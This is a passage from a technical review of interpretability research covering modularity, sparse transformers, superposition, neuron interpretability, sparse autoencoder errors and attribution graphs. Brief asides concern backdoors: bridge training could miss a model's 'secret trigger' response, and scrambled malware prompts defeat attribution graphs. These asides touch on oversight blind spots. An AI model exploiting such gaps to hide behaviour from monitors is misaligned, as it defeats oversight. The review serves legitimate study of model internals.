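Lee and colleagues tested four combinations of model and task, and one met the contract. BERT-small, a small language transformer, met it when sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 categories but failed when sorting news stories into four, with 21% disagreement. Two image classifiers, ResNet-34 and DeiT-small, also failed. One success and one failure with a single language model don't support a general difference between language and vision models, though the abstract describes language transformers as largely decomposable and vision models as often not.

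On the encyclopedia task, other ways of choosing which units or weights to delete show a trade-off between keeping the behaviour and separating the parts:

| How the components were chosen | Disagreement | Largest overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Learned masks, with all units equally likely to stay at first | 5% | 0.36 |
| Learned masks that start from the largest weights | 13% | 0.92 |
| Pruning individual weights (a method called Wanda) | 1% | 0.99 |
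| Pruning whole units with Wanda | 38% | 0.99 |
| Pruning units that carry little information about the label | 35% | 0.87 |

The components that best preserved the network's behaviour were nearly identical to one another, so they did not divide it into separate parts. For the image classifiers, no method kept the parts distinct without changing too many answers. Lee and colleagues attribute this to features that many classes share. It could also mean that the search missed a good division.

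Meeting the contract is weak evidence that components are separate, because the contract excludes near copies but accepts components that overlap as much as random ones. Each successful component kept half of the units. Two halves chosen at random share a quarter of all the units and together cover three quarters, so their overlap is 0.33. The largest overlap among the successful components was 0.36, which means that the most similar pair shared about half of their units. One component also gave a different answer from the original on 51% of its borderline inputs, and the combined classifier worked because the other components compensated. That component would be a poor guide to how BERT recognises its category.

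### Training networks to be separable

If ordinary training leaves a network's parts hard to separate, researchers can try to train a more modular one. The noise, L1 and wiring penalties described earlier make small networks more modular, but sometimes reduce their accuracy.

Filan and colleagues tried two other methods. The first adds a penalty, calculated from the connection graph, that falls as the network becomes easier to divide. In small, pruned digit classifiers it reduced the n-cut from 7.1 to 5.5, but test accuracy fell from 93.4% to 89.6%. The second method changes only the initial weights, strengthening those inside ten randomly assigned groups of neurons and weakening those between groups. In larger pruned classifiers this reduced the n-cut from 8.9 to 5.8, and accuracy stayed at about 98%. But about half of the connection weight still crossed between groups, and the method did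 little for convolutional networks. The low n-cut also isn't evidence that the groups do different jobs, because the method builds in the grouping before training.

A more drastic approach is to hold most of a transformer's weights at zero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues trained such models and searched for the smallest circuit that could perform each of several simple tasks. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text about equally well. Deleting a circuit's nodes from an otherwise intact model severely damaged the model's performance on that circuit's task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. A double dissociation would also require the model to still perform the other tasks after the deletion.

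Smaller circuits are easier to check for omissions, but they can still have them. Gao and colleagues could make a circuit as accurate as they liked by adding more connections, so the compact version is an approximation, and the connections it leaves out have some effect on the output.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, but that this isn't true of Pythia-70m, a dense model used for comparison. In a dense model, one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute something different to each. Counting the zeros, which need no explanation, a large share of a sparse model's weights can be understood one at a time.

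Making a model sparse leaves it less capable, and the follow-up paper describes sparse models as retaining only some ability to model language. The 16-fold figure doesn't reflect this loss, because it compares models that predict text about equally well, and a model with most of its weights at zero has to be larger to match a dense one. Nobody has shown that the method works at the scale of the models people use.

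Gao and colleagues also suggest a way to learn about an existing dense model. They train a sparse model alongside it, together with linear maps, called bridges, that translate activations between the two. The training requires text prediction to remain good when some layers come from one model and some from the other. This makes it more likely that the sparse model's circuits correspond to something in the dense model. But prediction can be good on average even if the bridges miss a rare behaviour of the dense model, such as a response to a secret trigger.

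## Superposition and interference: how much detail a network can lose

In the earlier example, two neurons store the quantities a and b along overlapping directions, and a linear map can still recover both because there are as many dimensions as quantities. If the neurons also have to store a third quantity, no linear map can recover all three. A network that represents more features than it has dimensions is using superposition. This causes interference, where an active feature changes the readings of features that overlap with it.

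### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer with two neurons represents three features, A, B and C, along the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). These are 120° apart, so the overlap between any two is cos 120° = −0.5. Later neurons read each feature by projecting the layer's activations onto its direction:

| Active features (each at strength 1) | Reading of A | Reading of B | Reading of C |
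|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If only A is active, a ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero, which removes the interference. If A and B are both active, their readings are each half what they should be. If all three features are active, they cancel out, and the layer is in the same state as when none is active. Adding the third feature therefore causes few errors as long as the features rarely occur together.

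With more features, some of the interference is positive, and a ReLU alone doesn't remove it. Five directions spaced 72° apart have an overlap of 0.31 with each neighbour and −0.81 with the other two. A neuron can ignore an overlap of 0.31 if its offset keeps it inactive below 0.5, but two features together can exceed that threshold. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives the example of a network that might mistake "dog" and "heart", active at the same time, for "apple". If apple's direction lies between the other two, the readings are:

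dog = heart = 1 − 0.81 = 0.19

apple = 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62

The network would detect an apple that isn't there and miss both the dog and the heart.

Whether this interference counts as a leak depends on the macro-variable. If the macro-variable is the projection onto the apple direction, nothing leaks to a neuron that depends only on that projection, because the interference is already part of its value. If the macro-variable is whether the picture shows an apple, there is a leak, because the dog and the heart change the neuron's response even though the picture still shows no apple. This kind of leak is easy to overlook because researchers often measure the projection but describe it as the presence of the object.

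### Interference in larger networks

In a space with 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. Interference from several features partly cancels, so with k features active it is typically about √k × 0.016. Suppose a network assigns random directions to 100,000 features and treats a feature as active when its reading exceeds a threshold of 0.5. With 30 features active, interference almost never reaches the threshold. With 100 active, interference is typically about 0.16, and around 70 inactive features will exceed the threshold by chance. Training could do better than random directions by keeping the overlap small between features that often occur together.

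Superposition may be common in some parts of a transformer and rare in others. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in the MLP neurons, because superposition everywhere would cause too much noise. This fits Elhage and colleagues' description of space in the stream as scarce. If so, each neuron could have a clear function while the neurons' outputs still interfere with one another in the stream.

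Interference also makes a network's weights misleading. Researchers can calculate the strength of the direct connection from one feature to another through the residual stream, but some of these connections come only from accidental overlap. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) defines interference weights as connections of this kind that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, many connections went unused across millions of tokens because the features they link were never active together. Like the switch in the XOR example that is always off in the data, such a connection has no effect on ordinary text, but an unusual input that activates both features could turn it into a leak.

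Features don't always combine by simple addition. Steering vectors change a model's behaviour when added to its activations. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) found pairs of these vectors that each steered a model towards one task but, when added together, steered it towards an unrelated one. He trained the vectors to do this, so the result shows that such combinations exist, but not that a model's own features often form them.

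### The dispute over mixed neurons

The InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars became a standard example of a mixed neuron, with superposition as the standard explanation. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata, who helped write *Zoom In*, argues that this explanation was wrong. *Zoom In* described a car feature that seemed to spread into several dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later use. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and attributes the confusing neurons in InceptionV1's late layers mainly to flaws in its architecture. With later improvements to the architecture, but the same model size and training data, 99–100% of last-layer neurons were easy to interpret.

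Cammarata also examined the language model Qwen3-32B. Its neurons can take negative as well as positive values, so Cammarata counted each sign, or pole, separately. Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an automated study that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

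The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata reasonably treats these as related. But the label "Titanic" still omits the steam engines, and there is a leak if the weak response to them affects the output. Counting jobs can't show whether the response has that effect, because the count covers what activates a neuron, not what later layers do with the activation.

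Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons contribute to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both the author of the fourth Gospel and John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. These inputs have little in common, so the neuron looks mixed if we label it by its inputs. It looks simple if we label it by its effect, which is to make the word "John" more likely in both cases. In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

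This is good evidence against the idea that most neurons are arbitrary mixtures. It is weaker evidence about leaks, because a neuron with one clear effect can still affect an output that the explanation attributes to something else. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of them represent concepts related to the fact. So if removing one neuron changes nothing, that doesn't show the neuron was irrelevant, because the others may have compensated for its loss.

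Mixed neurons wouldn't prove that a network's functions are mixed, since Saha and colleagues found separate subspaces in networks whose individual neurons looked mixed.

### Removing the weak activations

A more direct test is to remove weak activations and see whether the model gets worse. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) did this in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has many groups of neurons, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The chosen experts contain 4,096 neurons per layer. For each token, Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 strongest activations in each layer and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by 2.9%.

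The 320 neurons differ from token to token. A neuron that the test removes for one token may be essential for the next, so the result doesn't identify a fixed set of neurons that matter. To explain the layer, we would also have to predict which neurons will be strongest for a given token, which depends on the full micro-state of the earlier layers.

The average can also hide large errors. If the original loss is 2 per token, a 2.9% increase is 0.058. That could be a rise of 0.058 on every token, or a rise of 5.8 on one token in 100 and no change on the rest. A rise of 5.8 divides the probability of the correct token by about 330. Improvements on some tokens can also offset damage on others, because the loss measures how well the model predicts the text rather than how much its predictions have changed. Comparing the original and new predictions token by token would come closer to measuring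 the leak, particularly if the comparison included the worst cases. The choice of texts matters too, as testingthewaters points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026).

Tigges and colleagues also tested how much of a neuron's effect a written description captures. They had an AI model use the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations, token by token. The simulated values reversed 73% of the reversible damage from removing the neuron. The other 27% roughly indicates the size of the leak, because it depends on details of the activations that the simulation didn't reproduce.

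*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) objects that the 320-neuron figure comes from only one model. The figure also leaves out a shared expert that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues left unchanged. If we count the shared expert, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons rather than 7.8%. If we rank all the active neurons together, the model needs 12% of them to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%.

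The group then applied the same limit to 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. In each of the four families of dense models, which use all their neurons for every token, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the larger model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed rose about twentyfold:

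| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

For someone who wants to explain a prediction, the number of neurons seems to matter more than the share. Nobody can read 286,000 descriptions for one token, although one description might cover many neurons that do similar things. If Shone and Dunlap's upper figure of 1% applied to all 286,000 neurons, about 2,900 of them would each contribute two unrelated concepts to that prediction.

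Some of the apparent simplicity of neurons in mixtures of experts may come from the router. Their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens, but inneratom-ai found this only for the tokens the router had sent them. In two models, grouping the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. The group hasn't repeated this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where routing depends much less on token identity.

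### Two hundred neurons for one choice

Far fewer neurons are enough to explain one narrow choice. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs, such as "are" rather than "is" after "The parents". They estimated how much each neuron contributed to this preference, kept those that contributed most and set the rest to their average activations. For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs of sentences to find the circuit and tested it on 40 new pairs.

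Let s be how much higher the model scores the correct verb form than the incorrect one. They calculated

faithfulness = (s with only the circuit − s with no neurons) / (s with all neurons − s with no neurons)

using averages over the test sentences. "No neurons" means that every neuron is at its average. Completeness uses the same formula but keeps everything except the circuit. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so low completeness is better despite the name. For example, if s is 4 with all neurons, 0 with none, 3.8 with only the circuit and 0.4 with only the others, faithfulness is 0.95 and completeness is 0.1.

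A circuit of about 200 neurons came close to perfect on both faithfulness and completeness, for which a lower score is better. The low completeness score shows that the neurons outside the circuit couldn't make the choice by themselves, which faithfulness alone would not have revealed.

This test found 200 neurons and the previous one found hundreds of thousands mostly because the two tests measure different things. Average activations can retain whatever the sentences have in common, such as the fact that a verb comes next, so the 200 neurons may explain why the verb is plural but not why the model produces a verb at all. Faithfulness is also a ratio of averages, so a circuit can score 1 even if it makes the preference too strong in one sentence and too weak in another.

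### Flat regions and sharp boundaries

Interference and weak activations matter less if later layers shrink small differences. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) tested this in language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They ran two prompts, A and B, and recorded the residual-stream vector for the last token after the first layer. For each of 50 points on the line from A's vector to B's, they ran prompt A again with that point in place of its vector and measured how far the final layer's vector moved.

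For unrelated prompts, the output barely changed near either end of the line and jumped somewhere in between. The median over 1,000 pairs of passages from English books showed the same pattern. The jump was sharper in larger models and sharpened during training, while the output of models with random weights changed almost steadily. Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts stable regions. Between two dissimilar prompts, a model seemed to cross only one boundary, even though hundreds or thousands of the gates that control its neurons switched sign on the way. The region is a good macro-variable for the next token because many micro-states within it lead to nearly the same prediction.

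Some of Janiak and colleagues' results fit this picture less well. When they replaced "a cloud of mist" with "a cloud of dust", the output changed steadily rather than in a jump. They infer that both prompts lie in one region. But a steady change means that position within the region still had some effect, and the size of that effect can't be read from their curves, which show each change as a share of the total. They also report that Gemma is an exception to the overall pattern.

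In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026), Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues found similar regions in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They traced circles through activation space and measured how much several layers stretched or compressed each part. The layers compressed the space around an activation from real text and stretched the space between two such activations. Most pairs of artificial activations with the same average and covariance as real ones had no such barrier of stretched space between them. Barrier height distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with a score of 0.938 to 0.996, where guessing would score 0.5.

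Artificial activations also became more like real ones as they passed through further layers, which suggests that the model corrects some errors. But a change that crosses a boundary can have a large effect. When Finlayson and colleagues moved Llama 3 8B Instruct's activations at one token into the region associated with refusal, the model refused a harmless request. The same layers can therefore shrink or amplify a small difference, depending on how close the activations are to a boundary.

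### Removing interference but keeping features

A network that shrank every small difference equally would lose weak features along with the interference. To compute with features in superposition, a network needs to respond more to a single feature's direction than to a mixture of several. Linsefors doubts that correcting errors this way would be worthwhile. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) looked for such correction in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* by disturbing activations at layer 2 and measuring the effect at the second-to-last layer.

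They obtained likely feature directions from pairs of prompts that differed in one concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". For two such directions, they measured how far they had to push the activations along each one, and along mixtures of the two, before the effect reached a set threshold. Let u and v be the pushes along the two directions, each as a fraction of the push needed along that direction alone. The mixtures that just reached the threshold closely followed the curve

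uᵖ + vᵖ = 1

If p is 2, a push along a mixture of two directions takes effect at the same total size as a push along either one alone. If p is larger, the mixture needs a bigger push. In Gemma-2-9B, the median p was 2.30 over 318 pairs of concept directions, compared with 1.97 to 2.02 for three kinds of control. Five other models also had values above 2 for concept directions. This matters for superposition because a response with p = 2 can't favour more directions than the space has dimensions.

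The effect is small, though. At p = 2.3, an equal mixture of two directions needs a push only about 5% larger than either direction alone. The true value of p may be higher, because directions from pairs of prompts only approximate the model's features. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 for the true directions and fell to 2.3–2.6 when the directions were moderately wrong. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also acknowledge that the flat regions may reflect general robustness rather than the correction of interference.

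A disturbance can remain in the activations even when it hardly affects the next token. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) notes that a small change in output may hide a large shift in the model's internal state. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026), researchers gave models two copies of a sentence, disturbed the activations of one, and asked which copy had been disturbed. The models often identified the correct copy, so the disturbance could still influence an answer even if it would have made little difference to an ordinary continuation of the text.

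### Low precision, single weights and rounding

Language models also tolerate small errors in their weights. To save memory, people often store each weight with 8 or even 4 bits, and the model usually performs nearly as well as before, even though 4 bits can distinguish only 16 values. This is partly because the rounding errors cancel. If a neuron adds 4,096 inputs with independent rounding errors of the same size, the total error is typically about 64 times a single error, not 4,096 times.

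Some individual weights are far less expendable. In 2024, Mengxia Yu and colleagues reported that removing a single "super weight" could ruin a language model. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirms this for OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B. But setting the largest weights to zero did no harm in Qwen2.5-1.5B or Gemma-2-9B-it, even though the Qwen model's largest weights (1.20) were bigger than OLMo-1B's (0.83). Size alone therefore doesn't show whether a weight is critical, and unusually large activations seem to matter too. The Qwen and Gemma models may also have critical weights that aren't among their largest.

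Super weights show that a detail's share of the network is a poor guide to its importance. Removing one weight out of a billion destroys nearly all of the network's performance, even though removing thousands of weak activations may do little harm. A super weight isn't itself a leak, because it is the same for every input and so can't explain why two inputs with the same feature value lead to different outputs.

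Rounding during a calculation can also change what a model writes. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order may depend on which other prompts the computer processes in the same batch. The difference usually has no visible effect, but when two candidate tokens have almost equal scores, it can decide which one the model writes, and every later token then depends on that choice. If rounding changes one choice in 10,000, it will alter about 1% of 100-token answers and 63% of 10,000-token answers.

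*Neuron Persona Library*, an online collection of replies from Qwen3-8B, gives an example under extreme conditions. The replies come from pushing each of the model's 442,368 neurons up and then down, asking "Who are you?" each time, and always taking the highest-scoring token. In 34,220 of the 884,736 final replies, the model said it was someone or something other than an AI. The strong pushes were about as large as the whole residual-stream vector, so they probably left many activations near a boundary. Under these pushes, about a third of replies differed when only the batch changed. The personas were more stable. Of 580 clear ones tested in three batch arrangements, 536 reappeared.

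## What sparse autoencoders leave out

If a layer's features overlap, a list of separate features should describe the layer better than a list of its neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to provide that list, but its reconstruction ĥ of an activation vector h leaves an error, e = h − ĥ.

The SAE's units are the proposed macro-variables, and e is the detail they omit. If the units screened off e from the network's output, changing e while holding the units fixed would not change the output.

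### Putting the reconstruction back

The usual test sets e to zero. Researchers run the network on some text, replace h with ĥ at one layer, run the later layers as normal and measure how much worse the network predicts the next token. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ran this test on nine language models, using SAEs with at most 64 active units per token. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the loss rose from 2.510 to 2.625, which on average divides the probability of the correct token by about 1.12.

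Many researchers report a more flattering number, called loss recovered. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, define it as

loss recovered = 1 − (loss with ĥ − normal loss) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

"With zeros" means every activation in the layer is set to zero, which ruins the model's predictions. If this raised Qwen's loss to 12.5, the SAE would recover 98.8% of the loss. A score near 100% may therefore only mean that the reconstruction is much better than zeros.

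A higher loss is evidence of a leak, but the loss might also rise because ĥ is a state that the network never reaches by itself, in which case any disturbance of the same size would do similar damage. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) recounts two earlier findings. SAE errors raised the loss more than random disturbances of the same length did, but no more than disturbances along the difference between two real activations. The errors therefore seem to lie along directions in which real activations differ, and the network responds to those directions.

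### Structure in the error

In 2024, Engels and colleagues measured how much of the error e can be predicted from the activation h. They fitted a linear map from h to e on 150,000 activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models and tested it on 97,000 others. The map explained about half of the variation in e, ranging from 15% to 72% across dictionaries. A similar map explained 70–95% of the variation in the squared length of e. Large and small dictionaries also had large errors on mostly the same tokens.

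The predictable part of the error likely contains ordinary features that the dictionary hasn't learned. The map starts from the full activation, so it doesn't show that the error can be worked out from the SAE's own features. The predictable part shrank as dictionaries grew, while the unpredictable part stayed about the same size in the middle layers as long as the number of active units was fixed. Choosing the active units with a better algorithm reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but left the unpredictable part almost unchanged.

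Restoring either part of the error reduced the loss roughly in proportion to that part's size. The part that persists in larger dictionaries therefore also affects the output, so a bigger dictionary may never eliminate the leak.

Training an SAE on a narrower subject can reduce the error it leaves. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs only on medical questions and answers and compared them with Gemma Scope, a public set of general-purpose SAEs. At the same size, the medical SAEs explained about 15–20% more of the variance and left a smaller amount of predictable error. This supports the idea that much of the predictable error comes from missing features. But someone has to know in advance which subject matters, and a medical SAE is of little use for finding a behaviour that nobody expected.

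### One direction that inflates the score

The most common score for an SAE is the share of the activations' variance that it explains. In many language models, this score mostly measures how well the SAE reconstructs a single direction. A few entries in the residual stream take enormous values at certain tokens, often the first one in the text. These massive activations attract attention to those tokens and vary little with the text's content. They are so large that one direction, the first principal component, accounted for 70–99.9% of the variance in the ten models that Delisle and Tan studied.

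Let w be this direction's share of the variance. Let U₁ be the fraction of the variance along it that the SAE fails to explain, and Uᵣ the fraction of the remaining variance that it fails to explain. Errors along perpendicular directions add up when squared, so the total unexplained fraction is

U = w U₁ + (1 − w) Uᵣ

SAEs reproduce the dominant direction almost perfectly. In these models it contributed less than 0.3% of the total error, so we can drop the term w U₁:

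Uᵣ ≈ U × 1/(1 − w)

For Qwen-2.5-7B, w is 0.99888, so the correction factor is about 893. The SAE leaves 0.037% of the total variance unexplained, which would normally appear as a score of 99.96%. Multiplying 0.037% by 893 gives 33.0%, so the SAE misses about a third of the variance outside the dominant direction.

| Model | Share of the dominant direction (w) | Unexplained, total | Unexplained, outside the dominant direction | Rise in loss with ĥ |
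|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 0.115 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 0.081 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 0.089 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 1.28% | 28.4% | 0.238 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.67% | 21.7% | 0.080 |

By the usual score, the Qwen SAE is about 180 times as accurate as the Gemma SAE, yet replacing the model's activations with its reconstruction harms the model's performance more. The corrected score, which excludes the dominant direction, predicts this harm better but still poorly. Pythia's SAE has less error than Qwen's by that score, but its reconstruction does twice as much harm.

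As a remedy, Delisle and Tan remove the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. For Qwen, this reduced the unexplained content from 33.0% to 21.8% and the rise in loss from 0.115 to 0.065. In the other models, it recovered at most 5% of the unexplained content, so most of what their SAEs miss has another cause.

The problem doesn't affect every published dictionary. The corrected and uncorrected figures differ by only 2–5% in the original Gemma Scope, in Llama Scope and in OpenAI's dictionaries for GPT-2, partly because some designers rescale the activations first. In Gemma Scope 2 the corrected figure is about twice the uncorrected one.

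The dominant direction also distorts judgements about which features matter. Researchers often rank an SAE's units by removing each one from the reconstruction and measuring the damage. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 top-ranked units had no counterpart in a second SAE trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 units chosen at random. The SAE had built the dominant direction from dozens of partly aligned units whose other components cancelled out. Removing one unit upset this cancellation, and that disruption accounted for nearly all of the damage in the four models where Delisle and Tan checked.

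Some useful features that seem to be missing from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) are in its dictionary but ranked too low. In Pythia-1.4B, Delisle and Tan tried to change the model's choice between "is" and "are" by copying the values of five highly ranked SAE units from another sentence. This never worked with the original ranking, but with the same SAE it worked in 32% of cases when they excluded units aligned with the dominant direction.

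### Feature absorption

An SAE can reconstruct activations perfectly and still have misleading features. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a case that arises when one feature implies another. For example, "short" starts with S, so a feature for "short" never occurs without a feature for "starts with S".

Let A be the general feature and B the specific one, with perpendicular directions a and b of length 1. When only A is present, the activation is a. When both are present, it is a + b. An SAE with two units can reconstruct both cases in either of these ways:

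| | Unit 1 adds | Unit 2 adds | Total activation for a | Total activation for a + b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate units | a | b | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Absorption | a | a + b | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

With absorption, unit 1 takes the dot product of the activation with a − b, which gives 1 for a and 0 for a + b. The unit appears to represent A but is inactive whenever B is present. Neither solution has any reconstruction error, so the sparsity penalty favors the one with the lower total activation. If A occurs alone in 20% of inputs and with B in another 5%, the average total activation is 0.30 with separate units and 0.25 with absorption.

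Chanin and colleagues also prove that the penalty falls steadily along a path from separate units to full absorption, so gradient descent can follow that path. Their proof lets unit 2's direction grow longer, which many designs forbid, but the conclusion also holds if each direction must have length 1. Unit 2 then needs an activation of √2, or about 1.41, to add a + b, which is still less than 2. Training similarly favors absorption in SAEs that keep a fixed number of active units, because absorption frees one unit to represent something else.

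Unit 1 is inactive for both "short" and "table", even though the network represents that one starts with S and the other with T. So a lower-level detail, the particular word, leaks into the general feature by determining whether it is active. Putting the reconstruction back into the network can't reveal this leak, because the reconstruction is perfect.

Chanin and colleagues found a real example in an SAE for the third layer of Gemma-2-2B. One unit is active for most words that start with S, and anyone who looked at its strongest examples would label it "starts with S". But it is inactive for "short", and a unit specific to that word is active instead. The "short" unit's direction overlaps only slightly with the "starts with S" direction that a linear probe finds. However, the unit is about five times as active as the general unit normally is, so it contributes about as much of the probe's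 direction. Removing the "short" unit made the model much worse at naming the word's first letter. Removing only the part of the unit outside the probe's direction had no significant effect.

"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries, and no choice of size or sparsity eliminated it. The count is probably too low because it includes a case only if the general unit is completely inactive and a single other unit clearly takes over.

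One proposed remedy is a nested dictionary, also called a Matryoshka SAE, in which a small group of units has to reconstruct the activation both alone and as part of a larger group. Suppose unit 1 is in the small group and unit 2 is only in the larger one. When both features are present, the small group's squared error is 1 if unit 1 is active, because only b is missing, and 2 if unit 1 is inactive. Turning unit 1 off adds 1 to the error and reduces the sparsity penalty by at most λ, the penalty's weight, so absorption increases the total loss when λ is below 1.

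Nested dictionaries protect against absorption only if the general feature is in a smaller group than the specific one. If both enter at the same level, the incentive for absorption remains. The calculation shows why nested dictionaries should reduce absorption, but it doesn't show how much would remain in a large model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) suggests them as a possible solution but doesn't test them.

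Units can also respond to surface details instead of meaning. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a unit that is active for "wait" both when a text abandons a line of reasoning and when it asks someone to wait by the entrance. When such cue words were removed, two ordinary kinds of SAE detected fewer than 5% of the cases in which a text abandoned its line of reasoning, while an SAE trained on activations averaged over passages detected 66%. But averaging discards differences between individual tokens, so it may move the leak elsewhere.

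### Error nodes in attribution graphs

Reconstruction errors become a bigger problem when researchers trace a computation through many layers. Ameisen and colleagues traced computations with cross-layer transcoders, close relatives of SAEs that read the residual stream and use a sparse set of features to predict what the blocks of neurons will add to it. When they replaced all the neuron blocks in an 18-layer model with transcoder features, the modified model predicted the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. The test was harder than ordinary text because they had excluded prompts on which the original model was wrong or very confident.

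To study a particular prompt, researchers add every reconstruction error back and build an attribution graph, a diagram of how features influence one another and the output. Each error becomes a node that influences later features but has no inputs, so the graph doesn't show where the error came from. The output matches the original model's exactly, but only because adding the errors back guarantees a match.

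Two scores measure how much of the computation the features account for. The completeness score is the share of the direct input to important nodes that doesn't come from error nodes. The replacement score is stricter, because it counts only influence that can be traced back to the words of the prompt. In one example graph, completeness was 0.80 and replacement was 0.61, so 39% of the influence on the output started at error nodes.

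The two scores differ because errors accumulate along a path. If errors supply a fifth of the input at every step, 64% of the influence is still traceable after two steps and 41% after four. Graphs made with ordinary transcoders, each of which covers one layer, usually have longer paths. For the same prompt, one such graph had almost the same completeness (0.78) but a replacement score of only 0.37.

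These scores also leave out an important part of the model, the computation of its attention patterns. The graphs treat attention as fixed, so they show what information moved between tokens but not why. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" mainly to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as the right year.

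Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs by disturbing features and comparing the effects with those in the original model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would be a perfect match). The differences grew considerably over more layers. This test is more informative than checking that the outputs match, because the method doesn't guarantee success.

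In some cases, the errors hide nearly all of the model's computation. One prompt was a request for malware, written in scrambled spelling, and the model refused it. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. The transcoder probably failed because the prompt was unlike its usual training text. But people who monitor a model for misuse are especially interested in prompts like this.

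### Units that match a feature but never respond to it

A unit's direction can also be misleading. Researchers often count a feature as found if some SAE unit points in nearly the same direction. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, July 2026) tested this practice on a toy network that represents 22 known features in eight dimensions. For each feature, Bal chose the unit with the closest direction, ignoring sign, and checked whether that unit was ever active when the feature was present. If it wasn't, Bal called it causally inert, since removing an inactive unit changes nothing.

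In a deliberately poor SAE, the features in 17 of 22 matched pairs (77%) were inert, but Bal identifies only one of the 17 as meeting the usual standard, a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. The abstract's claim that up to 77% of the features that met this standard were inert is therefore overstated. In a repeat of the audit that counted only features above that threshold, 3 of 18 were inert in the poor SAE and 2 of 22 in a good one. In a test on GPT-2, 7 of 83 concepts passed a lower threshold of 0.5. One of the seven was inert, but seven is far too few to estimate a rate.

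Still, the two inert matches in the good SAE were close, with cosine similarities above 0.999. The toy network stores some pairs of features in opposite directions, such as d and −d. A unit with direction d matches both if we ignore the sign, but it responds only to the feature stored along d because its activation can't be negative.

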